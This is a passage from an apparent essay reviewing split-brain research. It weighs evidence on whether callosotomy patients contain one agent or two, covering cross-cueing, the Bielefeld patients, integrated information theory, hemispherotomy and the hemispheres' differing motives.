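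Pinto and colleagues also argue against cross-cueing by estimating that a cue carries at most about one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, whereas most of their tasks needed more. Choosing among four equally likely options, for example, takes two bits. But L.B. got around this limit by receiving several small signals in a row. He could name one of eight possible digits, which takes three bits, by counting and waiting for a single "yes". A limit on each cue therefore mainly limits speed, which again makes the missing response times important.

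The mechanisms also differ in what they imply about the number of agents. If each hemisphere can steer both arms, two agents might share a body without either having its own hand, and the experimenter could no longer tell which one had answered. Rich transfer of information below the cortex would make it more plausible that the halves still form a single agent. Cross-cueing resembles communication between two agents, but a single agent can also cue herself, as people do when they count on their fingers or run through the alphabet to recall a name, because some information in their heads is hard to reach directly.

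### DDC's misplaced confidence

In 2023, Pinto and colleagues tested DDC again to examine the awkward consequence of their model. In the first experiment, two shapes, each a square, circle or triangle, appeared for 0.12 seconds, too briefly for him to look from one to the other. DDC said whether they were the same or different, then rated his confidence from one to three. In half of the 144 trials both shapes were on one side, and in the other half there was one on each side.

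When both shapes were on one side, DDC did better than chance, and he was more accurate when he felt more confident. With one shape on each side he was at chance, even when he was confident. Yet he was highly confident on 52% of these trials, compared with 21% of the trials with both shapes on one side. He said the task was much easier when the shapes were on either side of the centre. People with intact brains say the same, but they are right, because those shapes are closer to where they are looking.

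DDC did not know that he was failing the comparison task. He felt that he had a seamless view of the screen while he was unable to compare its two halves, which makes patients' reports that they feel unchanged less convincing. His case also makes the 2017 confidence ratings harder to interpret. Those ratings were informative, since the patients were both confident and right. But DDC was confident on the comparison task without having the information it required, and a left hemisphere that had received an answer by cross-cueing could presumably also feel sure of it.

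To explain the result, Pinto and colleagues propose two routes between the hemispheres. In an intact brain, the splenium joins the two halves of the scene quickly and automatically, and people have no insight into how. DDC has lost this route but still relies on it because he gets no signal that it is gone. The second route, perhaps below the cortex, is slower and deliberate, and carries more abstract information, such as the idea of a circle. He uses it only when a task forces him to.

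In the second experiment, a square or a circle appeared on one side. Once the experimenter had checked that DDC was looking at the centre again, a question mark or an X appeared on the same side or the other. He had to answer "X" if it was an X, and name the earlier shape if it was a question mark. He was right on 80.8% of trials when the two items were on opposite sides and 74.2% when they were on the same side, a difference that could easily be chance.

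If nothing had crossed between DDC's hemispheres and the left had done all the answering, he would have averaged about 62.5% on the opposite-side trials. When the shape was on the left and the symbol on the right, the left hemisphere would have seen only the symbol. It would have been right every time there was an X and half the time there was a question mark, for an average of 75%. When the shape was on the right and the symbol on the left, it would have known the shape but not whether to name it, so it would have been right about half the time. DDC did considerably better than 62.5%, so some information probably crossed.

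But little information needed to cross between the hemispheres. The shape was one of two, and the symbol was one of two, so a single bit was enough on any trial, which is as much as Pinto and colleagues think a cue can carry. They consider cross-cueing unlikely here because it would take a deliberate strategy, which a patient would notice, and their patients have never mentioned one. L.B. did mention a strategy, but only after he had named digits in a laboratory where researchers were looking for one.

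The paper also calls DDC's memory of the first shape "almost perfect", which overstates the result. On the trials with a question mark, he named the right shape 68.7% of the time when the two items were on opposite sides and 58.7% when they were on the same side. Anyone who understood the instructions and saw the question mark would have been right half the time by guessing between two shapes. The experiment is reasonable evidence that DDC can combine information from the two sides, but weak evidence that one mind has easy access to both.

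### Separate work and shared attention

Other experiments tested whether the hemispheres can work at the same time without interfering with each other. In 1994, Steven Luck, Steven Hillyard and colleagues gave split-brain patients a visual search task, in which they had to find a target pattern among other items. When the items were spread over both sides of the visual field, so that each hemisphere saw half of them, the patients found the target about twice as fast as when all the items were on one side. People with intact brains got no such benefit. This suggests that the patients' hemispheres were each searching their own half of the items at the same time.

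Jeffrey Holtzman and Gazzaniga had found something similar for memory in 1985. They showed a different sequence of positions on each side and then asked whether a new sequence matched. Split-brain patients could remember both sequences, while people with intact brains could not. The cut improved the patients' performance, which is difficult to explain as mere damage.

Most people who try to draw a different shape with each hand at the same time find that each drawing distorts the other. In 1996 Elizabeth Franz, Gazzaniga and colleagues found that callosotomy patients could do this without such interference. Their hands still moved in time with each other, so the operation had separated the spatial plans for the two hands but left their timing linked.

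Volz and colleagues consider the search and memory results compelling evidence for two separate streams of visual consciousness. Pinto's group is less convinced, because in some experiments people with intact brains have also done better when the items were divided between the two sides. Volz and colleagues reply that the comparison group did not show this advantage in these two experiments. They are probably right that the cut gave the patients an extra capacity for parallel work. But parallel work does not prove that these patients have two agents, just as it does not prove this of healthy volunteers who track moving objects.

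Attention seems to be less divided. De Haan and colleagues list several results in which what happens on one side affects the other. A cue on one side that tells patients where to expect a target speeds up their response to a target on the other. Patients also show the attentional blink across the two sides. Like healthy volunteers, they can miss a target that appears a fraction of a second after one they have just spotted, even when the two are on opposite sides. The P300, an electrical brain response that may mark the moment when someone becomes aware of a target, was smaller when targets appeared on both sides at once, as if the hemispheres were drawing on a shared resource.

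A shared system for directing attention probably lies partly below the cortex. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the superior colliculus may help the right hemisphere attend to the whole visual field, and that unified attention may help to unify control of movement. Such a system would turn the patient's body in one direction at a time, which matters for agency because much of deciding what to do is deciding what to look at. But it would not by itself make the two hemispheres one agent, just as two people who both turn towards a loud bang are still two agents.

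### Where the dispute stands

In the 2020 review, researchers from both sides of this argument, including Pinto, de Haan and Lamme as well as Volz and Hillyard, tried to agree on what the evidence showed. They agreed that perception is largely split, that choosing and carrying out a response seems to be unified under certain conditions, and that patients differ a good deal. They also agreed that the evidence cannot settle whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two. The results would fit either two agents who coordinate their behaviour or one agent with an unintegrated stream of experience.

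The classic studies and the newer ones may disagree because the hemispheres communicate poorly soon after surgery and patients then gradually learn to use whatever routes remain. Pinto's two patients had had their operations decades before he tested them, and according to an article in Discover, his team acknowledged that patients might develop new mechanisms or even new connections in that time. If so, the 2017 study could be right about its patients and the classic account could be right about patients who have recently had the operation. In their review, the researchers who proposed the silent-choice test urged others to give the same tests to as many patients as possible while they still can, because surgeons now rarely perform the full operation.

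New patients then became available in Bielefeld, Germany, where surgeons had operated on several adults in the previous few years. Researchers presented results at a symposium in March 2026. The abstracts, published in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), are short and have no tables of results, so they need more caution than full papers.

In his 2026 abstract, De Haan defended the Amsterdam findings without adding new data, but he softened the conclusion. The 2017 paper had said that cutting the callosum "does not create two independent conscious perceivers within one brain", while the abstract says only that it "does not necessarily" create two independent conscious agents. The newer claim is much easier to defend and close to what the joint review had already accepted.

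Michael Miller, a long-standing colleague of Gazzaniga's, reported that the Bielefeld patients with complete callosotomies showed strong disconnection effects in bedside tests. Some also did a computerised version of the 2017 task with eye tracking, and Miller's team found "no indication of a unified control system across hemispheres".

This is the most direct challenge so far to the claim that one agent controls the whole body. But Miller's abstract doesn't report how many patients did the task or their scores. Eye-tracking alone can't explain why the results differ, since Pinto's team had used it too. A better-preserved anterior commissure probably doesn't explain DDC's success either, because surgeons had removed most of his. The time since surgery is a more promising explanation, and researchers can test it. If patients learn to unify their control, the Bielefeld patients should get better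 at crossed trials over the next ten or twenty years, and measuring their response times along the way might show how they do it.

Even if patients did improve in this way, it would not be obvious whether two agents had learned to cooperate well or a brain that briefly housed two agents had gone back to housing one. Correct answers on crossed trials would look the same in both cases.

Another study of the Bielefeld patients suggests that the outside world could help keep two hemispheres in step. *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, a conference poster by Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), reports scans of eight patients, six with complete callosotomies and two with partial ones, first at rest and then during 15 minutes of film. The researchers measured functional connectivity, or how closely activity in different parts of the brain rises and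 falls together. Earlier scans of the group at rest had shown that a complete cut destroyed most of the normal synchrony between the hemispheres, although some networks for sensation and movement still seemed to be in step. During the film, synchrony between the hemispheres increased in many areas, including some outside those networks.

The film could have had this effect without reconnecting anything, because both hemispheres were receiving the same story at the same time. Two strangers watching the same film in separate scanners would also show some matching activity, so synchrony on a scan is poor evidence that two regions are communicating. De Haan and colleagues cite a patient with all the major commissures cut whose activity in at least two regions was as well correlated between the hemispheres as a healthy person's. Some of that correlation may have come from shared input, such as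 scanner noise.

Santander and colleagues suggest that shared input may also help patients coordinate their behaviour "outside the brain". In daily life the hemispheres share most of their input, as Sperry noted, and every action of the body reaches both as a new event. That could keep two agents aligned well enough to seem like one, even with very little direct communication between them. The poster reports no behavioural results that test this, and the patients only had to watch. A useful next step would be to show each hemisphere a different film and then ask the patient to make a decision.

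## How little connection is enough to keep one agent?

On the classic account, BT, one of the Bielefeld patients, should have ended up mostly split. His surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but, Fernandez reports, had to stop about a centimetre from the back because a nearby artery was becoming congested. BT kept a small piece of his splenium. When Michael Miller's team gave him the usual bedside tests almost six years later, he passed them all.

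Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared BT with three patients, NR, TJ and LJ, whose surgeons had cut the callosum completely. All four still had their smaller commissures and produced speech with the left hemisphere.

The fibres of the callosum roughly follow the layout of the cortex, so those at the front connect frontal areas, those further back connect touch areas, and those in the splenium connect visual areas. Based on this standard anatomy, BT should have been able to pass on what he saw but not what he felt.

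### From one hand to the other

In the most telling test, an experimenter lightly touched a point on one of a blindfolded patient's fingers. On uncrossed trials, the patient had to point to that spot with the thumb of the same hand. On crossed trials, the patient had to point to the matching spot on the other hand with that hand's thumb, which requires the hemisphere moving the thumb to have information about what the other hemisphere felt. Some patients raised the matching finger instead of pointing. Guessing would have been right on 20 to 25% of trials.

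To compare patients, Bekir and colleagues calculated a disconnection score, the proportion correct on uncrossed trials minus the proportion correct on crossed ones. A score of 0 means crossing made no difference to accuracy. A score of 1 means the patient was always right when one hemisphere could do the whole task and always wrong when both had to take part.

| Patient | Callosum left | Months since surgery | Same hand | Other hand | Disconnection score |
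|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm of splenium | 70 to 87 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0 |
| NR | None | 6 | 7/8 | 3/8 | 0.50 |
| TJ | None | 34 | 26/26 | 4/30 | 0.87 |
| LJ | None | 26 | 3/4 | 0/3 | 0.75 |

BT did as well on the other tests. He counted the fingers an experimenter held up on either side of his visual field, and on nine trials out of ten he could say whether the numbers on the two sides were the same. He named four of five objects placed in his left hand and all five placed in his right. He copied patterns with coloured blocks and made gestures on spoken command equally well with each hand.

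TJ's results were close to the textbook pattern. When an experimenter put an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing there, although she had easily located touches on that hand. With her right hand she could not arrange four blocks into a square, and after some effort she said that something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then completed five of six patterns. Her remark about her vision resembles P.S.'s story about the chicken shed, since her left hemisphere apparently had no information about why the task was so hard.

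### How firm is the result?

These were bedside tests, and the researchers often stopped early to spare a patient frustration or because time was short. The score in the last column doesn't reflect this. LJ's 0.75 comes from seven trials, and a person who could locate half of the touches would fail three in a row one time in eight. TJ's four out of thirty is much stronger evidence, because someone with useful transfer between the hands would be unlikely to do so badly.

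NR is the hardest patient to classify. He located three of eight touches on crossed trials, which does not differ reliably from guessing, but a person who could locate half of them would do that badly more than a third of the time. He named three of five objects held in his left hand. Bekir and colleagues count this as a failure because, assuming a guesser would be right 20% of the time, it just missed their threshold for statistical significance. The 20% figure is reasonable only if he knew which five objects to expect. Otherwise, he would be very unlikely to name three correctly by luck. He also copied the block patterns perfectly with both hands, possibly because his family had him practise similar tasks, and made only one mistake when following spoken commands with his left hand.

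So NR may have been less divided than the other two. He was also the youngest and had the most recent surgery. If patients recovered simply by having more time to adapt, he should have looked the most divided.

BT's results are easier to interpret, because he got nearly everything right and it takes few trials to show that somebody can do a task. But he is one patient, and nobody tested him in the months after his operation. Miller has since reported, in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstracts, that "a couple of" patients with partial cuts showed no disconnection on any task.

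The study also measured only whether information passes freely between the hemispheres, which is one of several things that matter for counting agents. Bekir and colleagues call this "functional unity" and define it as the absence of a disconnection syndrome. They did not test whether the hemispheres could choose independently or had separate goals. BT's results give no particular reason to suspect a second agent in his brain. The other patients' hemispheres shared little detailed information, which is consistent with two agents but does not establish that there are two.

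### Signals that take a detour

The companion paper *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, October 2025) reported the resting scans in which a complete cut had destroyed most of the synchrony between the hemispheres. Patients with partial cuts kept that synchrony across much of the brain, even when only a centimetre of splenium remained. Fernandez writes that BT's brain looked fully synchronised, although the surgeon had removed most of the direct links between matching areas.

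The team found signs of "unusual routing", in which networks at the front of the brain seemed to reach the back and then possibly cross over the surviving strip. Miller interprets this to mean that two areas can work together without a direct connection if signals can travel between them through other areas. How divided a brain is therefore depends on whether any route with enough capacity still connects its two sides, and a count of severed fibres is a poor guide to this.

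The structures below the cortex do not seem to provide such a route in recently operated patients. In a conference poster, *Structure-function dependencies in large-scale networks*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) used the measured connections of healthy adults to simulate removing the callosum. The remaining subcortical connections could not support widespread coordination between the hemispheres. This agrees with the findings in NR, TJ and LJ, who kept all their subcortical links and still showed disconnection. They also kept the anterior commissure, which had been enough by itself to join the two sides in Sperry's animals.

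An older case points the other way. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, a scanning study of callosotomy patients, describes a patient scanned about four decades after a commissurotomy. Activity still matched between the hemispheres in the visual cortex and in the back of the default mode network, a group of areas that become more active when people daydream or remember. The patient could also match shapes and letters shown on opposite sides of the visual field. The paper attributes this to subcortical routes, perhaps through the cerebellum. Such routes may have taken over some of the communication between the hemispheres during those forty years, or the patient may have been unusual from the start.

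### Years of repair, or a minimum number of fibres?

Bekir and colleagues offer two explanations for BT. One is that his brain reorganised in the years after surgery and used the splenium to carry signals that had once crossed further forward. The other is that there is a threshold size above which a remnant can support full integration.

Earlier patients with a similar remnant fit both explanations. In 1971 Gordon, Bogen and Sperry reported no disconnection in two patients with partial cuts, but they had no scans to confirm what the surgeon had left. In 1989 Risse and colleagues described a patient who kept only the splenium and had trouble transferring some kinds of information, but they tested this patient within about six months of surgery. Another patient, JKN, also had selective problems, but his tests were probably within a year of surgery, and his remnant may have been smaller than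 BT's. A fifth patient, DB, supposedly failed to name objects held in her left hand, but in the original report she succeeded 75% of the time.

The two explanations predict different results if researchers tested such a patient repeatedly from the first week. If BT's brain reorganised, a similar patient should fail the touch tests at first and then improve. If only the size of the remnant matters, the patient should pass or fail from the start and not change much. Both may be true, since a brain may need a certain number of fibres before it can reorganise around them. Miller suspects that most of the reorganisation happens in the first year, and his team has begun scanning patients repeatedly after surgery.

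It is unclear how touch could cross through the splenium, although the splenium does not carry only visual information. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the information crossing may be more abstract than raw sensation. BT's right hemisphere might send "tip of the index finger", where an intact callosum would transmit the feeling of the touch. If so, more sensitive tests might reveal a loss in BT, and the bedside tests may not have measured what the front of the callosum does.

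The human callosum is roughly seven to ten centimetres long, so if its 250 million axons were spread evenly, BT's remaining centimetre would still contain tens of millions of them. His case shows that a brain can lose most of its main link and still work as one. It doesn't show that a thin link is enough, because tens of millions of axons are still a large number of channels.

People born without a corpus callosum (callosal agenesis) often have no disconnection syndrome, which shows that the callosum itself is dispensable. Scans of some of them have revealed unusual fibre bundles that cross through the midbrain and the lower part of the forebrain and connect the left and right parietal cortex, which would explain why touch still transfers between their hands. A brain that develops without a callosum can apparently form another connection between the hemispheres. Nobody has shown that an adult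 brain can do this after a complete cut, and TJ's had not done so three years after her operation.

### One complex or two

Bekir and colleagues looked for the point at which information stops passing freely. Some theories of consciousness go further and give a rule for counting the subjects in a brain. Such a rule might not count agents, but it specifies how much connection a single mind needs.

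The most explicit rule comes from integrated information theory, which the psychiatrist Tononi set out in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004). He proposes that a system is conscious to the extent that it has many possible states and cannot be divided into separate parts without loss, and he measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi). In his example, a digital camera's sensor with a million on-off light detectors meets only the first condition. It can be in an enormous number of states, but the detectors don't affect one another, so each would work exactly as before if the chip were cut into a million pieces.

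To calculate Φ for a group of elements, such as clusters of nerve cells, one first splits the group into two parts, A and B. One then replaces A's outputs with random noise, so that A sends B every possible signal, and measures how much of the variety in B's responses comes from A. This is the effective information from A to B:

EI(A→B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB)

H is entropy, a measure in bits of how many different states something can be in and how evenly its time is divided among them. H(AB) is the entropy of the two parts combined. If A has no effect on B, the expression equals zero. One then repeats the calculation from B to A and adds the two results.

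The next step is to repeat this for every way of splitting the group in two and find the split across which the least information passes, relative to the size of the parts. Φ is the effective information across that split. The camera chip has a Φ of zero because it can be divided in many ways without losing any information.

The last step is to calculate Φ for every possible group in the system and discard any group that lies inside a larger group with a higher Φ. Tononi calls the remaining groups complexes and identifies them with subjects of experience.

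He applied this to a toy version of a split brain. The network in *An information integration theory of consciousness* has two "hemispheres" of eight elements each, joined by links that represent the callosum. A seventeenth element, which represents the subcortical structures, sends signals to all the others. With the callosal links in place, the sixteen cortical elements form a complex with a Φ of 72 bits. Adding the subcortical element makes a larger complex with a Φ of only 10 bits, presumably because so little information passes between that element and the rest.

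When Tononi cuts the callosal links, the two sets of eight elements lose their direct connection. The effective information between them is then zero, so the sixteen elements stop being a complex. Each hemisphere becomes a complex of its own, because it has a Φ of 61 bits and no longer lies inside a larger group with a higher value. A third complex of low Φ still joins both hemispheres to the subcortical element, and Tononi accepts that the hemispheres remain one entity in this weak sense. He compares this weak unity to the emotional arousal that split-brain patients seem to share.

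The joined network scores only 11 bits more than each half does alone. Slightly weakening the callosal links could therefore be enough to make each half score higher than the whole, at least in this network.

### A few axons

Suppose a surgeon cut the links in Tononi's network one at a time, and the Φ of all sixteen elements fell from 72 to 65 and then to 60, while each half stayed at 61. At 65, the halves are still part of a larger group with a higher Φ, so they don't count as complexes. They become complexes when the Φ of the whole falls to 60. In the 2004 version of the theory, the sixteen elements would still be a complex too, because Tononi allows complexes to overlap. There would be two main subjects and a slightly less integrated one that included both.

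Later versions of the theory rule this out with an axiom called exclusion, under which only the group with the highest Φ can have an experience. The change from one subject to two then has to be sudden. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist and prominent supporter of the theory, described this change in his abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. He argued that as the scalpel moves through the callosum, cutting "a few axons" will at some point push the Φ of the joined cortex below that of one of the hemispheres, and a single mind will then "fission into two independent minds".

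Koch thinks the Bielefeld results support this. The patients with complete cuts showed disconnection, while BT, who kept a strip of splenium, "retains a single mind". The strip's position at the back also fits Koch's view, shared by others, that everyday experience depends on a "hot zone" in the temporal, parietal and occipital cortex.

The evidence supports Koch's claim less than it seems to. Cutting a few axons out of 250 million would barely change how much information crosses, so patients just above and just below his critical point would behave almost exactly alike, and bedside tests could not tell them apart. We would expect BT's success and TJ's failure on any theory in which the hemispheres need a reasonable connection to share information, including theories in which unity fades gradually. Testing Koch's claim would require calculating Φ for a human brain. Tononi concedes that this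 will not be easy, even for patients who cannot report their experiences and would benefit most.

Koch's claim about the back of the brain is easier to test. If a surgeon cut the callosum from back to front and stopped early, the patient would keep a strip at the front. On Koch's view, that patient could have two minds while a patient with an equally large strip at the back had one. Miller has raised the same question about the direction of the cut. There will probably be few such patients, because surgeons seldom perform the operation.

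If one subject suddenly split into two, two agents would not have to appear at the same moment either. The hemispheres would have the same memories, habits and plans as a second earlier, and could inform each other nearly as well as before. Their information would begin to differ only to the extent that the remaining fibres failed to carry it, and their goals might take much longer to differ, if they ever did.

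### What other theories predict

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed it into a model of the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run at once without awareness, and information becomes conscious when a network of long-range connections broadcasts it to all of them, including those for speech, memory and planning. After a complete callosotomy each hemisphere keeps its own long-range connections, so the theory seems to imply two workspaces, if the right hemisphere can sustain one alone. BT would have one workspace, because a signal selected for broadcast on one side can still reach the other.

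This theory comes closer than Tononi's to giving a count of agents, because information in the workspace is by definition available for deciding what to do. It also suggests a different kind of threshold, since in Dehaene's model a signal either fades or sets off a burst of activity across the whole network. A weak link might therefore let a strong signal spread to both hemispheres but stop a faint one. A patient with a remnant near the threshold could have one workspace for a loud noise and two for a whisper, so the number of minds would depend on the strength of the signal as well as on the wiring.

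Victor Lamme, who with Pinto and de Haan proposed the model of one agent with split perception, also developed recurrent processing theory, which holds that a visual experience arises when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones and the areas keep exchanging activity in loops. Cutting the callosum would remove the loops that join the hemispheres but leave those within each hemisphere intact, so each should still produce experience of its own half of the scene. That fits patients who can see a shape on either side but cannot compare shapes across the two sides. The theory has no rule for deciding whether two unconnected sets of loops belong to one subject, so it allows for Lamme's single agent but doesn't require it.

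A minority of researchers think experience originates below the cortex. Cottier (2026), in *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, describes the position of the neuropsychologist Mark Solms and others, who point to children born almost without a cortex. Doctors often classify these children as being in a vegetative state, yet some of them seem conscious. Damage to certain parts of the brainstem, by contrast, abolishes consciousness. If the brainstem generates experience, a callosotomy should not create a second subject, because it leaves the brainstem whole. It would only make the cortex worse at sharing details between the hemispheres. Penfield and Eccles held a similar view in Sperry's time.

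Tononi instead explains these facts by comparing the brainstem to an external switch that keeps the cortex ready to respond. In his account, the brainstem is necessary for consciousness but exchanges too little specific information with the cortex to belong to the main complex, just as the seventeenth element did not belong to the sixteen.

Split-brain patients offer some evidence that a shared switch for sleep and waking survives the operation. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* used electrical recordings of sleeping patients with complete cuts. It reports that the slow waves of deep sleep spread less between their hemispheres than in intact brains, but that neither hemisphere began to sleep alone, as can happen in dolphins and some other animals. So the hemispheres still seem to fall asleep and wake up together. Two agents could share a sleep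 schedule, but if something below the cortex controls when both hemispheres are awake, neither can be fully independent of it.

### A hemisphere with no way in or out

Some children with severe epilepsy have a more drastic operation called a hemispherotomy. The surgeon disconnects a damaged hemisphere, or a large part of one, from the other hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem, but leaves it in the skull with its blood supply. Unlike a hemisphere after callosotomy, the disconnected tissue receives almost no information from the senses and cannot move any part of the body. The rest of the brain keeps working, and patients can lead satisfying lives. If cutting connections alone could create a second mind, these patients would be the most likely to have one.

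*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) uses scalp recordings taken from ten awake children before the operation and at least six months after it. In seven of the children, the surgeon had isolated a whole hemisphere. The researchers measured how steeply the strength of the brain's electrical activity falls as its frequency rises. The fall is gentle in people who are awake and steep in deep sleep or under anaesthesia, when slow waves dominate.

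After surgery, slow waves of less than two cycles per second dominated the isolated cortex. Signal power fell with increasing frequency as steeply as it does in other children during deep, dreamless sleep, reaching values typical of deep anaesthesia and the vegetative state. The connected cortex in the opposite hemisphere looked awake. In some patients, this pattern was still present years after surgery.

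Colombo and colleagues tentatively conclude that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness. They are cautious because people sometimes report dreams after waking from deep sleep, when the cortex also produces slow waves, so slow waves do not prove that experience is absent.

A second team found activity that looks more like waking life. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy and 24 healthy volunteers. In the eight patients whose isolated hemisphere had little damage in the relevant areas, activity in parts of the default mode network still rose and fell together much as it did in the volunteers. Other areas normally become quieter when this network becomes more active, but that opposition had weakened. Two patients had also been scanned before the operation, and in both, a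 network that had spanned the two hemispheres had become two separate ones.

Bauer and colleagues treat this kind of activity as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Its presence is limited evidence of consciousness because, as Colombo and colleagues point out, such networks can also persist in coma, under general anaesthesia and in deep sleep. The electrical recordings are probably better evidence, and they suggest sleep. As a more direct test, Bauer and colleagues propose stimulating the isolated hemisphere and measuring how complex its response is. A sleeping cortex tends to respond to every stimulus with the same simple wave.

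All the theories can fairly easily explain why a sleeping hemisphere would lack experience. On the subcortical view, cutting the hemisphere off from the brainstem would end its experience. Integrated information theory gives the same result, even though the connections within the isolated hemisphere are mostly intact. Tononi argues that Φ also depends on how ready nerve cells are to respond in different ways, and in deep sleep they mostly fire together or fall silent together, which leaves few distinct states.

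The isolated hemisphere is not a second agent, whether or not it dreams, because it cannot act and has no current information to act on. Callosotomy cuts much less and leaves each hemisphere awake and connected to the senses and muscles, so it can raise the question of a second agent.

### Two brains with a bridge

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are the opposite case. The twins were born joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the structures deep in each brain that relay most sensory signals to the cortex. This bridge is presumably how the taste of Krista's ketchup reached Tatiana. It is hard to say how much else crosses it, or how reliably.

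The twins' brains are connected below the cortex, but nobody who knows them thinks they are a single agent, which suggests that such a connection isn't enough to make one. A split-brain patient also has two cortical systems connected only, or almost only, below the cortex, yet most people who meet such a patient think they have met one agent. The amount of connection therefore cannot explain why we judge the two cases differently.

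Under the rule for counting complexes, the twins are two subjects, assuming that the bridge carries much less information than passes within each brain. Koch's reasoning implies that if someone added fibres to the bridge one by one, the two minds would at some point abruptly become one. The theory counts subjects by how information is integrated. It does little to explain what they want, and doesn't settle whether the single mind would like ketchup.

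The twins also differ from a split-brain patient in what the link connects. Each twin has two hemispheres, a callosum and a brainstem of her own, and has had her own body and memories since birth. A split-brain patient's hemispheres were parts of one system for decades before the operation. They still get hunger, tiredness and pain from one body through one brainstem, so they have much less to disagree about.

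## Do the separated hemispheres want different things?

P.S.'s hands pointed to a shovel and a chicken because his two hemispheres had received different pictures. The hemispheres would have given different answers even if they had exactly the same goals, so the result doesn't show that they wanted different things. Most of the classic experiments likewise show that one hemisphere can lack information the other has.

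Two hemispheres have different motives only if they would still choose differently with the same information. Suppose two friends have each read half of the reviews of the local restaurants, and they disagree about where to eat. If they agree after swapping reviews, they only had different information, but if they still disagree, they have different tastes.

### Counting the bosses

According to LeDoux and colleagues, the neuroscientist Donald MacKay thought that a split brain should count as two minds only if each half had its own independent system for assigning values to events, setting goals and ranking possible responses.

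MacKay (1980), in *Conscious Agency with Unsplit and Split Brains*, bases this condition on how information flows through any system that pursues a goal. The system compares information from outside with criteria that determine whether and how it acts. A person sets a thermostat's criterion by turning the dial, but an animal has to set and reorder its own criteria. MacKay calls whatever does this the supervisory system, and he counts agents by counting supervisory systems.

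MacKay's example is a radar-guided machine that directs missiles, built entirely in duplicate for reliability. Suppose someone cuts the links between the two copies one by one. Once the radars are separate, feeding them different signals could make the machine send conflicting commands to its missiles. MacKay argues that it would still be one director, as long as a single central evaluator determined what counted as on target. Conversely, one undivided computer can run two independent chess players.

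MacKay compares split-brain surgery to separating the radars. It leaves intact the deep central structures, including the hypothalamus, that he thinks are responsible for the most basic evaluation. He compares a conflict between a patient's two hands to "a quarrel in a sub-committee" under one boss. He wrote that there was no evidence of a second boss and that the idea was neurologically implausible. But three years earlier, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga had claimed to find one in patient P.S.

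### A draftsman and a racing driver

The researchers needed to ask P.S.'s right hemisphere a question without letting the left hemisphere know what it was. An experimenter asked the question aloud with the key word missing, as in "Would you spell the name of your favorite blank?", and then flashed the missing word, such as "girl", in his left visual field. P.S. could not name the flashed word on any trial. He answered by arranging Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand and occasionally with some help from his right hand.

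This was a better test of motives than matching pictures, because he could spell anything he liked. He spelled "Paul" for who he was, "Liz", his girlfriend's name, for his favourite girl, and "car" for his favourite hobby. For the job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", but when he talked about his future, he often said he would be a draftsman.

The two answers may not have conflicted, because the questions were different. The right hemisphere was asked, "If you had your choice, what job would you pick?" Shortly after the session, someone asked P.S. what he would like to do for a living, and he said, "Oh, be a draftsman, I guess." The first question invites a more fanciful answer than the second, so a boy with an intact brain who loved cars could easily give both answers. P.S. also often talked about cars in ordinary conversation, so his left hemisphere presumably liked them too.

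Two rating tests compared the hemispheres more directly. In the first, the researchers flashed 16 words to each hemisphere separately, and P.S. rated each one by pointing to a number from 1 ("good") to 7 ("bad"). The right hemisphere's ratings were consistently more negative. About a month later they used 16 personal words, such as "Mom", "school" and "beer", and a five-step scale from "like very much" to "dislike very much". The two hemispheres gave 12 of these words the same rating and differed by one step on three others. They differed by three steps on "dope", which the right hemisphere rated more favourably.

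Two people pointing at random would agree on about three of the 16 words, so 12 is a high number. It doesn't show that there was only one evaluator, since two brothers might also agree about Mom, school and beer. But the right hemisphere rated "drafting", one of the near-agreements, more favourably than the left did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it wanted a different career.

The first test is the better evidence for different motives. LeDoux and colleagues did not report how consistently one hemisphere would rate the same word twice, so some of the differences may have been ordinary inconsistency. But inconsistency alone would not repeatedly lower one side's ratings, so something was making the right hemisphere's responses more negative that day.

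P.S. was calm and appealing on the day his hemispheres agreed, and difficult to manage on the day they disagreed. The researchers suggest that each hemisphere could sense that the other felt differently, and that this made him anxious and aggressive. But a bad mood could equally have come first and affected the right hemisphere's ratings more than the left's. Two days are too few to tell, especially since the words and the scale had also changed.

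P.S. is still probably the best case of a right hemisphere with wants of its own. The researchers cautioned that he shows what is possible after the operation, not what is typical.

### Different feelings about the same past

In 1995 the psychiatrist Fredric Schiffer went to Eran Zaidel's laboratory in Los Angeles to compare the feelings of the two hemispheres. He had come to think that many of his own patients, whose brains were intact, had two personalities, one for each hemisphere. He published the experiment in 1998 with Zaidel, Joseph Bogen and others, and describes it in *Dual-Brain Psychology* (Schiffer, 2022).

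L.B. saw a different word on each side of a screen, such as "happy" on one and "dishonest" on the other. Schiffer asked, "How much do you feel ___?", and L.B. answered for both words at once by pointing with each hand to one of five pegs that ran from "none" to "extreme". Over 35 words, his left hand gave higher ratings to positive words and lower ratings to negative ones than his right hand did. Schiffer concludes that L.B.'s right hemisphere had a better opinion of L.B. than his left hemisphere did.

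The 1998 report gave a more mixed picture of L.B. than the later summary does. His right hemisphere did seem to regard him more positively, but it also seemed to feel more loneliness and sadness.

The other patient, A.A., could not read the words on the left, so Schiffer asked him questions aloud and both hemispheres heard them. A.A. had already told Schiffer that he had been bullied as a child and that it no longer bothered him. His hands gave similar answers on most subjects, but on several questions about the bullying, his right hand indicated that he was no longer upset while his left hand indicated that he was still extremely upset.

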